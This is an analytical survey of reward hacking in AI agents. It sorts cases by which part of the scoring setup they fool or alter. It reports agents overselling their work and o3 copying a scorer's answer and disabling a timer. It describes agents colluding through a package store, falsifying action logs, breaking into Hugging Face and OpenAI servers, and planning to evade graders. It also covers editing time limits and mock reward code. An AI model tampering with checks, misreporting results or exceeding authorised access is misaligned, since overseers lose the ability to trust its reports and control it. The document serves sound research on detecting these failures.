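Coding agents summarize their work at the end of a job, and many users have little else to judge it by. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, measures how often agents oversell their work. It covers about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. It counts an agent as overselling, deliberately or not, if the agent gives the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, when it could easily have given an accurate one.

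| Sessions | Number judged for overselling | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent had to ask its user for a series of design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented a summary of the decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page.

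The AI model Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and a second model argued against each severe verdict before it was accepted. This method can overcount misleading claims, because it includes those the agent later corrects, and it can miss omissions, which are harder to find in a long session. The SWE-chat figures also mostly describe one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the two sets of sessions involve different users and tasks, so the gap between their figures is hard to interpret.

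Transluce drew on Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research. Greenblatt reports overselling in his own work with AI agents and says he probably sees more of it than most people do, because he often gives them hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. By the calculation above, persuasion should earn the most reward on such tasks. The sessions show agents misleading the people who judge their work, but neither source traces this to a particular reward, such as human approval. An agent could also oversell because it learned from people who do.

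## How do solutions tamper with scoring and training code?

An agent tampers with scoring and training code when it alters part of the system that scores it, instead of fooling that system through its normal input. The altered part may be a test file in the agent's own folder or a program on a computer it has no permission to use. Its location matters when we judge a case, because a model that rewrites a nearby test file may have misunderstood what it was allowed to change, but misunderstanding is a poor explanation for most break-ins at other companies.

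Reading a scorer's answer and submitting it counts as an automated-evaluator exploit, not tampering. Many of the cases involve both reading and altering, because agents usually have to learn how a scorer works before they can alter it.

### Files in the agent's folder

The simplest cases, such as the rewritten tests in ImpossibleBench and Countdown-Code, require only the ability to edit a file. Programmers legitimately update tests whenever they change what a program should do, so the ImpossibleBench edits are clear violations only because the models had instructions to stop and report a faulty test.

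An agent can also search for the scorer's files without changing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reviews a training run that contributed to an unreleased research model. As training went on, the model more often searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of its tools. OpenAI had adjusted its monitor to catch such behaviour, which could raise the overall count but doesn't explain why the rate rose during the run.

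### The program that runs the test

Interfering with a scoring program while it is running takes more skill. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described several such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. The scoring program computed the correct answer for comparison, then ran and timed the kernel. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program traced back through the programs that had called it, found the scorer's answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, which made the measured time meaningless.

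This case crosses two boundaries. Returning the scorer's own answer exploits an automated evaluator, and disabling the wait alters the scoring code, so the primary class is scoring and training code. Either trick alone would have been of limited use, because a copied answer still takes some time to return and disabling the wait doesn't help a kernel that gives the wrong answer.

METR found that o3 hacked the reward in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks. One likely reason is that agents on RE-Bench could often see how the scorer worked and were trying to get the highest score possible, not just to pass. The rate on RE-Bench also varied widely by task, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. Both overall rates cover reward hacks of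 every kind, so they don't measure how often o3 altered scoring code.

o3 could tell that its users would object. METR asked it ten times whether cheating of this kind fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR then tried adding instructions such as "Please do not cheat" to a task, and o3 still cheated in most runs. On ImpossibleBench, by contrast, strict wording cut o3's cheating by more than half. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the ImpossibleBench instructions also gave the model an alternative to cheating, which may work better than a prohibition.

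In its technical report on the events of summer 2026, OpenAI describes a more recent case, which happened during training. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but could send the library inputs and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored, obtained the original and copied it into its submission. In its written reasoning, it wondered whether there was "a grading integrity issue" but continued. The copy earned a high reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

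### Limits on the run

Some agents alter the restrictions on their work. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI and academic collaborators in which language models propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. The researchers had placed few restrictions on what the system's code could do, and recommended isolating such systems more strictly.

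The AI Scientist only partly fits this class because the time limit it raised doesn't measure the quality of an experiment, although it helps determine whether there will be a result to judge. A human researcher might also raise the limit for a slow experiment, and that wouldn't be considered cheating if the researcher were allowed to set it, but here that decision belonged to the people running the system. The edit is better evidence that a model will treat a restriction like any other code it can change than that it will try to increase a score.

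In one case from the same OpenAI technical report, removing a limit did earn reward. During training, an agent was told to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself the same control and changed the time directly.

The post then showed exactly what the instructions required, so it is arguable whether the agent cheated or solved a badly made task too forcefully. OpenAI calls this kind of probing out of scope. It also says that, at the scale of its training runs, infrastructure faults make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

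### From a test to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store.

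Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

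The agents found a way to message each other through the package store. OpenAI traces this to training runs in May, when an agent that couldn't reach a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By late May, agents were also using the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this, but the people responsible for incident response did not grasp what it meant. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests.

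On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without exploiting anything. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. The agents spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

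METR's investigators, who worked with Redwood Research, describe three lines of attack:

| Plan | Progress by July 13 |
|---|---|
| Replace the target with an easier program | Agents built easier versions and got them into the package store's cache, but the investigators never saw the test load one |
| Falsify the record of their own actions | Agents made some commands appear to give results they had not given, but could not alter earlier entries |
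| Tamper with the grading | Agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after a run had ended, but found no general way to fool it |

Some agents put their own tasks at risk for these projects. A few volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether the system would load easier versions instead, knowing they would almost certainly fail if it didn't. Others tried to recruit agents that had little of their computing budget left and so had less to lose.

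METR found falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, such as a command to print one word that appeared to print another. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since the transcripts came from OpenAI, but OpenAI may have been describing different runs or a separate set of logs.

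The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in the platform's software to read confidential data and then to run their own commands on its servers. Once the first of these techniques worked, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 eventually took part.

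According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data, including material from a benchmark related to ExploitGym. None of this improved their scores, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

### What the agents were after

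OpenAI first said on July 21 that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* contrasts this with reports from August, which describe agents trying to conceal a cheat they had already worked out. METR concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because records of other ExploitGym runs might contain clues. Finding real solutions mattered less, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

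OpenAI's August documents are less consistent. The technical report still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but the shorter summary published the same day says that many continued to attack Hugging Face days after finding the right flag. METR's explanation fits that behaviour better, because seeking the answer gave an agent no reason to continue once it had one, while expecting to be caught gave it a reason to keep going.

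The hundreds of agents involved probably had more than one motive. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running the ExploitGym targets, which would have let it replace the targets. Others joined because they expected the research to be broadly useful and because they tended to help their peers. Some recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another decided not to run unauthorised code there and paused, but a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

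This account relies heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on AI systems' summaries of it. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes this.

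Nobody knows what a large share of the agents would have submitted, because they stopped at the same moment early on July 12, apparently shut down by something outside the runs. They included all the main coordinators of the attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, describes a test based on the incident. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that models can overreach without a message board full of other agents. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI built the test after the incident and may have trained the new model on similar situations.

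### OpenAI's own computers

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems, which was the closest this incident came to a change in the scoring code. Starting on July 9, one agent tried to make the package store distribute the agent's own program under the name of a trusted test program. If the test had loaded it, the agent could have run any command on its target and completed the task. The agent successfully replaced the program in the store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded the replacement.

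On July 19, agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said five agents had used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led to the discovery of the whole incident.

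The agents that changed the evaluation settings clearly belong in this class, since those settings were part of the scoring. Retrieving the grading code only involved reading, but the agents would have learned from it what the scorer checked, which is what the other agents had hoped to learn at Hugging Face. METR's investigation covered nothing after July 13, so its findings on the other agents' motive don't extend to these agents.

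The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Hugging Face's servers had no role in scoring OpenAI's test, so breaking into them did not alter any part of the scoring setup. On its own, the break-in was preparation for an exploit that never happened. The falsified records and the substituted program do belong in this section as attempts, because they altered, or were meant to alter, things the agents expected to affect their score, even though the scores stayed the same.

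### Attacks that left the scorer alone

Other developers and testers reported attacks on real systems in the same months. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

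In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide the behaviour. The models did roughly what the test asked, but to the wrong computers. Any score gained this way would have come from the hacking skills the test was supposed to measure, so these incidents look more like dangerous mistakes than attempts to cheat a scorer.

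The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. Those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs.

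In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. In behaviour that resembled the message board at OpenAI, an agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

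Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's systems. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did in such tests, and nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The error explains the behavior only partly at best, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

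AISI says that the agents acted to complete the challenge. If an agent had obtained the protected data by tricking a stranger, the testers would have rejected the result, so this would have been reward hacking in the broad sense. But the agents did not target the scorer, and AISI reports no attempt to find out how it worked. Their deception was aimed at people who stood between them and the data, not at raters.

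The agents also seem to have differed in what they knew. Anthropic's models were wrongly told in their instructions that nothing around them was real. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed and can't yet say when its agents understood they were acting in the real world. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was a third party outside the scope of their task. All three sets of agents attacked real systems, but only OpenAI's are known to have done so mainly to get past a scorer.

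### Cases that reached training itself

In the cases described here, every known alteration changed a test, a scorer, a record, or the environment a task ran in. None changed the code that updates the model itself. The AI Scientist did edit training scripts, but those scripts trained small models for its experiments, not the language models that ran the system. Researchers have also seen models edit a mock version of their own reward code, in training sequences built for that purpose.

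Several solutions affected training through the score. The models in Countdown-Code, the agent that copied the hidden library and the agent that changed the time on its post all tampered with something during reinforcement learning and earned reward for it. The training code worked as intended and made the behaviour more likely. An agent can therefore change what a model learns without access to the training code, as long as it can alter a test whose results feed into training.

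## Can every case be sorted, and how else have cases been sorted?

Most documented cases either fit one of the five classes or clearly cross no boundary. A few are harder to place, either because the part that failed could be named in two ways or because nobody specified what the agent was allowed to use. Other researchers have sorted cases by different principles, and their categories sometimes split or combine the boundary classes.

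### The DeepMind catalogue

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the best-known collection of specification gaming examples in April 2018, as a public spreadsheet with 30 entries. She merged several older lists, including the stories Lehman and colleagues gathered, and let anyone propose a case through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues reported that the catalogue held around 60 examples by April 2020. Each entry gives a short description, the people behind the experiment, the original source and whoever passed the story on. The sources range from journal articles to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner.

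Krakovna checks each submission against the definition of specification gaming and leaves out behaviour that is only surprising or a poor solution. The spreadsheet has no column for the part of the setup that failed, so anyone sorting the cases by boundary has to infer it from a few sentences of description.

Krakovna has used the list to argue that the problem needs general solutions. Someone who hears of one exploit tends to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, but this reply is less convincing after hearing of fifty exploits.

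That argument requires only that the cases happened. Counting them would not reliably show which kinds are common, because people report exploits that are striking or funny and rarely report runs where nothing odd happened. Publicity also brings in cases. In the discussion of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, a commenter credits "the recent attention" with a number of new submissions.

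An exploit also takes up one row whether it appeared once in a thousand runs or in every run. Karl Sims's simulated creatures fill three rows, for twitching, clapping their body parts together and falling over, although all three came from one project. The catalogue may have many simulator exploits only because researchers at the time worked mostly in simulators and the results made good videos. Calculating how often an exploit occurs requires the total number of runs, which METR had for o3 but the catalogue lacks.

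### Three other ways to sort

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort cases by the flaw in the proxy, the goal the agent is given. Suppose a city wants short journeys and little hard acceleration, which burns fuel. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes both aims but gives acceleration too little weight. It has the wrong concept if it measures congestion by average speed when the city cares about journey times. It has the wrong scope if it measures speed only on the highways, because the agent can push traffic jams onto side streets.

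*Reward Hacking Benchmark* sorts by what the agent did, and has six categories:

- Leakage: the agent takes answers from material that is near the task but not part of it.
- Tampering: it changes code or settings that the evaluation depends on.
- Sequence manipulation: it skips required steps and makes up their results.
- Proxy gaming: it satisfies a shallow check or a stand-in measure.
- Special-casing: it fits its work to the checks it can see.
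- Denial of evaluation: it tries to avoid a bad mark by crashing or stalling the grader.

A program assigns these labels from records of the agent's commands and file changes. If a run fits several categories, the program records them all and picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence, much as the boundary rule does.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by the weak point in the setup, which is the closest of the three principles to sorting by boundary. Its benchmark-auditing program, BenchJack, looks for eight flaws drawn from past incidents. The agent and the evaluator may share an environment (isolation failure), or the answers may come with the test. The evaluator may run code that the agent wrote, or an AI judge may follow instructions hidden in the agent's answer. The scorer may only match strings of text, or its logic may have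 gaps. The evaluator may rely on output that the agent can influence, or the agent may have more permissions than it needs.

The table sets the three schemes against the boundary classes.

| Boundary class | Flaw in the goal (Pan and colleagues) | What the agent did (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*) | Weak point (BenchJack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Wrong concept or scope | Proxy gaming | Trusted output |
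| Simulators | No match | No match | No match |
| Automated evaluators | Any of the three | Leakage, sequence manipulation, proxy gaming, special-casing | Answers with the test, instructions to the judge, string matching, logic gaps |
| Human raters | Any of the three | No match | No match |
| Scoring and training code | No match | Tampering, denial of evaluation | Isolation failure, running the agent's code, trusted output, excess permissions |
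| No boundary crossed | Any of the three | Proxy gaming | Logic gaps |

The flaw in the goal doesn't reliably show which boundary the solution crossed. A reward model that overrates length and a person who overrates confidence both have the wrong weights, but the boundaries are different. The scheme also has no category for simulator flaws or tampering, because a goal can be perfectly well written even when the simulator has bad physics or the agent can edit the score file. Krakovna and colleagues list three challenges that cover more cases: capturing the task in a reward, avoiding false assumptions about the setting, and preventing tampering.

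The other two schemes have no categories for simulators or human raters because they describe tests that programs and AI judges score. Denial of evaluation also fits awkwardly in its row. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a grader that crashes awards no credit, so the category there contains only failed attempts.

A single flaw that BenchJack describes can allow exploits of different classes. For example, an agent that shares an environment with its evaluator could read the answers, which would be an automated-evaluator case, or change the tests, which would go under scoring and training code. Some flaws do no harm until they combine with others. Wang and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench, which restores the official test files before running them but leaves other files that the agent has added. It also accepts the reported test results without checking them, so an added file could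 turn every result into a pass. This exploit needs two flaws, a shared environment and misplaced trust, but it crosses only one boundary.

The boundary rule also separates two flaws that look alike to a security engineer. An evaluator may run the agent's code, or an AI judge may follow an instruction in the agent's essay, and either way the evaluator is following instructions from the work it should be grading. But the code can change the scorer, while the essay leaves the judge's weights and instructions unchanged, so the rule counts the rewritten scorer as altered and the judge as fooled. A reader could fairly object that a judge following the agent's instructions is no longer the evaluator its designers built.

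Even schemes that start from the same idea can disagree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that skip the real reasoning, the evaluator, and the environment. The survey puts both rewritten tests and camera-angle tricks on the last level, on the ground that they alter the medium through which people oversee the system. That seems wrong for the robot claw that hovered in front of its camera, because the claw altered nothing and only moved to a place where it was free to go.

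### Organisms that played dead

Lehman and colleagues describe a case that tests the sorting rule well. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a computer. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so multiplied faster. To study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

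Replication rates stayed level at first, then climbed. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves. The system classified them as slow replicators and returned them to the population, where the inputs were different and they multiplied quickly.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then keep using them in the population. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself and removing organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors.

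Mutants that happened to stay still during the test survived and had offspring, and the others did not, so no organism needed to know that it was being tested.

The organisms are better classed as an automated-evaluator exploit than as a simulator exploit. The whole procedure resembled a test suite that tried each program on a few inputs, and a program that recognises its tests counts as an automated-evaluator exploit in ImpossibleBench. The test environment did stand in for the main population, as a simulator would, but a simulator exploit works in the simulation and fails outside it, whereas these organisms did nothing in the test and thrived outside.

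### Applying the rule

Two other cases in the catalogue show the difference between fooling a part and altering it. Both come from GenProg, a program that repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it. When it had to fix a sorting program, the check tested only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another task, the check compared the program's output with a file of correct output, and GenProg's solution deleted the file and printed nothing.

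In a third case, researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The examples alternated between the two kinds, so the networks could answer correctly by alternating their answers, and they learned nothing about mushrooms. The owner of the robot vacuum in the tweet rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its bumpers touched something. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

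The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes two cases in detail. In one, o3 had to search a large service log and list the identifiers that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the identifiers from it, which took two steps. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare some data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checks submissions, saw that the program never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission in limited time.

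| Case | Primary class | Also crosses | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms stop copying themselves in a test | Automated evaluator | – | The test used recognisable inputs |
| Mushroom networks alternate their answers | Automated evaluator | – | The order gave the answers away |
| GenProg's sorting program returns an empty list | Automated evaluator | – | An empty list counts as sorted |
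| GenProg's solution deletes the correct output | Scoring and training code | – | The comparison file was part of the scorer |
| Vacuum drives backwards | Sensor | – | Only the front had bumpers |
| Claw hovers in front of the camera | Human rater | Sensor | Viewers misjudged an accurate picture |
| o3 returns the scorer's answer and disables the timer's wait | Scoring and training code | Automated evaluator | The timer no longer worked as built |
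| Programs pass two easy tests and mislead their judges | Human rater | Automated evaluator | People's own checks had the same gap |
| o3 copies identifiers from the grader's file | Automated evaluator | – | It read the file but did not change it |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero invents its scores | Automated evaluator | – | The checker never opened the model |
| CoastRunners boat circles a lagoon | None | – | The targets reappeared by design |

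The rule sorts all eleven cases, but it puts five that have little in common in the same primary class. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls the copied identifiers leakage and the invented scores sequence manipulation. That distinction helps someone who has to repair the task, because removing the grader's file would have stopped the copying but not the invention of scores.

### A boundary nobody stated

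Hardly anyone would dispute what the designers wanted in the cases above, but they might in a case examined in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026). Hoang repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. Astra was told that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. It could access a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, and the instructions did not prohibit using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output.

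Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five new runs, Astra read the file first, never used the engine and lost every game. Hoang then tried 41 wordings to find the smallest addition that would stop Astra from using the engine without prohibiting it, and retested the five most promising in ten new runs each. When he replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in one run out of ten. It never used the engine with any of three short definitions that mentioned reasoning, but did so in three runs out of ten when the definition was only "Your own knowledge".

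Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Developers train Astra to use tools, so it could plausibly count the tools around it as part of its ability. The engine had no role in measuring, judging or recording the game, and the wins were real. Once the instructions defined the boundary, Astra stayed within it even though this meant losing. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a study of models that hack a game they can't win honestly, similarly warns that ambiguous instructions can make a model look misaligned when it isn't.

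Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, argues that this is little comfort. A tester can try dozens of phrasings and keep the one that works, but someone who relies on the system has to know in advance that it will do what they meant. Requiring a stated rule would also mean that most of the catalogue is not reward hacking. Nobody told Sims's creatures not to twitch, for example, and they couldn't have understood such a rule. Hoang himself grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves.

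Both sides are right, but about different questions. Whether a score measures what the tester wanted depends on the tester's purpose, stated or not. If the purpose was to measure Astra's own play, those 20 games measured the engine instead, and they belong under automated evaluators with the copied bug fixes. The other question is whether Astra knew it was cheating, and the experiment is weak evidence on that. Its silence about the engine shows little, since it was told to win a game and wasn't asked how. The evidence against o3 was stronger, because o3 told METR that its cheating went against the user's intentions.

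Benchmark designers have to decide whether unclear cases count as cheating. *CheatBench* (2026) includes 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions, which agents play against strong engines presented as another model's agent. The rules don't explicitly prohibit help from an engine, but the AI judge that reads the records counts asking for it as cheating. The agents get some hint that such help isn't allowed, since the designers switched off shell commands, web browsing and delegation. The judge also counts writing directly to the game's files as cheating, so its total combines exploits that the boundary rule would put in two classes.

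Sometimes the task's purpose is unclear. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), the same model downloaded and ran a leading human-written bot during a StarCraft tournament, and people disagreed about whether it had bypassed the rules or been resourceful. This is another automated-evaluator case if the tournament was meant to compare how well models write or play, but it isn't a hack if the aim was to find out who could field the strongest bot by any means. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that, in Atari games, whether the agent used a loophole doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know how well a learning algorithm maximises a score.

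### What the term covers

Researchers also disagree about what "reward hacking" means. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that people use it for two things. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that earns a high training reward but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. Diagnosing it requires knowing what the model trained on. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task someone gave it in words. A single transcript can show task gaming, whatever caused it.

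Faulty training rewards and gaming a task often occur together, as when a model learns to overwrite tests because training rewarded it for passing them. But a faulty training reward also produced OpenAI's goblins, and there the model wasn't cheating at a task. Models can also learn to game tasks without a faulty reward, by training on documents about reward hacking or even in training where every outcome is labeled correctly. For a model that pursues reward for its own sake, the distinction mostly disappears, because getting a high score becomes the task.

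The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the first meaning. The chess games and METR's results for o3 would then not count unless someone showed that training had rewarded such behaviour. The boundary classes work for either meaning, since the same test suite can be used to reward a model in training or to evaluate it afterwards. But a case's class is not evidence of how the model came to behave that way, and better tests in training may not remove behaviour that has another cause.

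The term "tampering" causes a similar problem. Krakovna has classed the boat race as gaming, because its score defined the goal badly. She has classed the blinking platforms in Q*bert as tampering, because the game implemented its scoring rules incorrectly. Under the boundary rule, the Q*bert case is a simulator exploit instead, because the agent didn't alter anything.

### How well labels agree

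The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a manual audit of 50 runs that the labelling program had flagged as exploits and 50 that it had not. The audit confirmed 47 of the flagged runs, or 94 percent. In the other three, the agent had listed the contents of a folder it shouldn't have needed but had not used what it saw. The audit found no exploits among the unflagged runs.

A sample of 50 can't rule out a modest number of misses, however. If the program had overlooked exploits in 3 percent of unflagged runs, a sample that size would still contain none of them about one time in five. A miss rate that high would matter on a benchmark where the models' exploit rates range from zero to 13.9 percent. The disagreements were also about whether an exploit had happened, which is easier to judge than its category. Nobody has yet had two people independently sort the same cases by boundary. They would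 probably agree about the deleted file but might well disagree about the organisms.

Manual review isn't a perfect standard either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed wrong, judging by the model's descriptions of its solutions. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported numbers in its own code by enough to change what the solution did. A reviewer who reads only the summary and not the code can be misled in the same way as the users of an agent that oversells its work.

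Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the exploits themselves. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own deliberately faulty checker, plus one secure checker. A solution that passes the faulty checker but fails the secure one has a known label. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses artificial transcripts that people have verified. They cover 54 kinds of hack in ten categories, and one transcript can have several labels. Context can still mislead a detector, which could miss the hack in one transcript because the simulated user trusts the agent and accepts its work.

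Combining such collections again requires judgement. *RH-Detect* translates the labels of many datasets into a single scheme, partly by matching keywords and partly by giving a whole file or dataset one category. Some translations are safe, such as filing a removed check under changes to the reward code, but others are guesses. For example, *RH-Detect* takes the label for ignoring the task's instructions in MALT, a collection of agent transcripts, and translates it as "test modification", although an agent can ignore its instructions in many ways without touching a test.

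## Does cheating of one class lead to cheating of another?

Suppose the office robot has learned to hide messes under rugs, and its owner takes the rugs away. What the robot does next depends on what training taught it. If it learned only the separate trick of covering messes with nearby rugs, it will scrub the floor or do nothing. If it learned the general aim of raising its score by whatever means is easiest, it would look for another weak point, perhaps by turning the camera to the wall or finding the score file.

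Practice at fooling one part of the scoring arrangement should make a model more likely to fool or alter a different part if training teaches a general aim, but not if it teaches separate tricks. The cleanest test is to move a trained model to a new setting without training it further, because a model that is still training could find a new trick by trial and error, just as it found the old one.

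### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model in a sequence of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The early ones rewarded the model for flattery and for agreeing with a user's politics. In later ones, it could raise its score by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The last environment, which the researchers used only for testing, let the model edit a mock version of the code that computed its reward.

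Training on the early environments increased gaming in the later ones. After the full sequence, the model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A version trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 attempts.

A rate of one in 730 is low, but chance is a poor explanation for it. The helpful version made no edits in 100,000 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 3 in 100,000, which would mean the sequence raised the rate at least 45-fold. Low rates also matter more in training than in a test, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. At one in 730, a million training attempts would include nearly 1,400 edits that could be reinforced.

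Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to game the early environments. Afterwards it edited its reward code less often, but didn't stop. The decrease suggests that the tricks aren't entirely separate, since retraining against flattery should otherwise have had no effect on how often the model edited the code. But if a single aim lay behind all of them, the retraining evidently didn't remove it.

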